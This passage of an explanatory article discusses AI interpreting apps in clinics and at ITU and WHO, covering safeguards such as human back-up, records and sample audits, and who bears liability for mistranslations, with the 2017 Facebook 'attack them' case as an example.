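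ITU's remaining tests are for meetings such as informal workshops, internal staff meetings and working groups that make no decisions. The tests are also limited to meetings that currently have no interpretation, so the app can't replace interpreters during the trial. AI interpreting is tempting because of its price, about $150 to $300 an hour for all the languages together.

WHO reached a similar position after testing Wordly itself. Neither organisation's policy is a permanent judgement on the technology. ITU cited market studies predicting that companies would solve most of the current problems within two years, by mid-2027.

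### Five safeguards and their limits

Staff can sort conversations by risk, using an app for directions and meal choices and an interpreter for consent, diagnoses and doses. Because the topic can change, staff also need a rule for switching to an interpreter partway through, such as stopping the app as soon as anyone mentions a medicine or a new symptom. The rule fails if the app mistranslates the symptom into something that doesn't sound like one.

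For predictable high-stakes questions, staff can use text that a person translated in advance, like the forms in Hoy's car. This prevents AI errors in the question but not in the patient's answer, unless the form limits the answer to a few choices.

**Keeping a human on call.** Some companies now sell AI and human interpreting together. In October 2026 Equiti bought Lexi AI to combine AI interpreting with a network of human interpreters in more than 250 languages, according to *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI to Pair Autonomous Language Models* (Pennic, 2026). But somebody has to ask for the human, and people who do so only when the conversation goes wrong will get help with obvious errors but not silent ones. Switching to a human at fixed points, such as before any prescription, would avoid this.

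A translator can't check what an ambulance worker told a patient if nobody kept a record of it. As the Kansas case showed, a useful record has to include both what people said and what the app produced. Recordings also create a privacy risk, so a hospital has to limit who can hear them and how long it keeps them.

One option is to tell both people that a machine is interpreting, as ITU plans to do through notices to participants. In a clinic, a warning gives the patient a chance to ask for a human interpreter, repeat important details or keep some things private. But a patient in pain may agree to anything that gets treatment started. A human should translate the warning beforehand, because the app could mistranslate it.

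ITU plans to have its language staff assess 15 minutes of each test meeting afterwards. If serious errors occur at random about once an hour, a 15-minute sample has a 78% chance of containing none. A three-hour meeting would have about three such errors, and the assessors would usually hear none of them. Twelve samples from different meetings, three hours in all, would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

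Sampling is therefore a good way to measure a product's accuracy but a poor way to protect individual patients. Suppose St James's used an app for all 9,382 conversations, 5% of them had a serious error, and bilingual staff checked one conversation in a hundred. They would find about five of the 469 errors. That would show the hospital that it had a problem, but the other 464 patients would not be told about the errors in their conversations.

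### Who is responsible when it goes wrong?

Under 45 CFR 92.201, American hospitals and clinics must provide language help and can't make patients bring their own interpreter or pay for one. But the rule has no provision on who compensates a patient who takes fifty milligrams because an app mistranslated "fifteen". The patient might blame the nurse who relied on the app, the hospital that bought it or the company that made it.

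Lopez Vera proposes dividing responsibility. Hospitals would be responsible for what they buy and how staff use it, and companies for being open about their products' limits. Regulators would set minimum standards and require independent audits for high-stakes uses. Briva-Iglesias warns that AI can instead shift responsibility between clinicians, interpreters and health systems until it is unclear who holds it.

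The person harmed by an error may not have used the system. In October 2017 a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". The Professional Interpreter describes how Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew. Israeli police arrested the man and questioned him for several hours, and reports at the time found that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest. Facebook apologised.

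That mistake was easy to prove because the Arabic caption was still available. The patient with the wrong dose would need a recording of both the nurse's words and the app's translation. If the hospital keeps neither, she may have no way to show what she was told.
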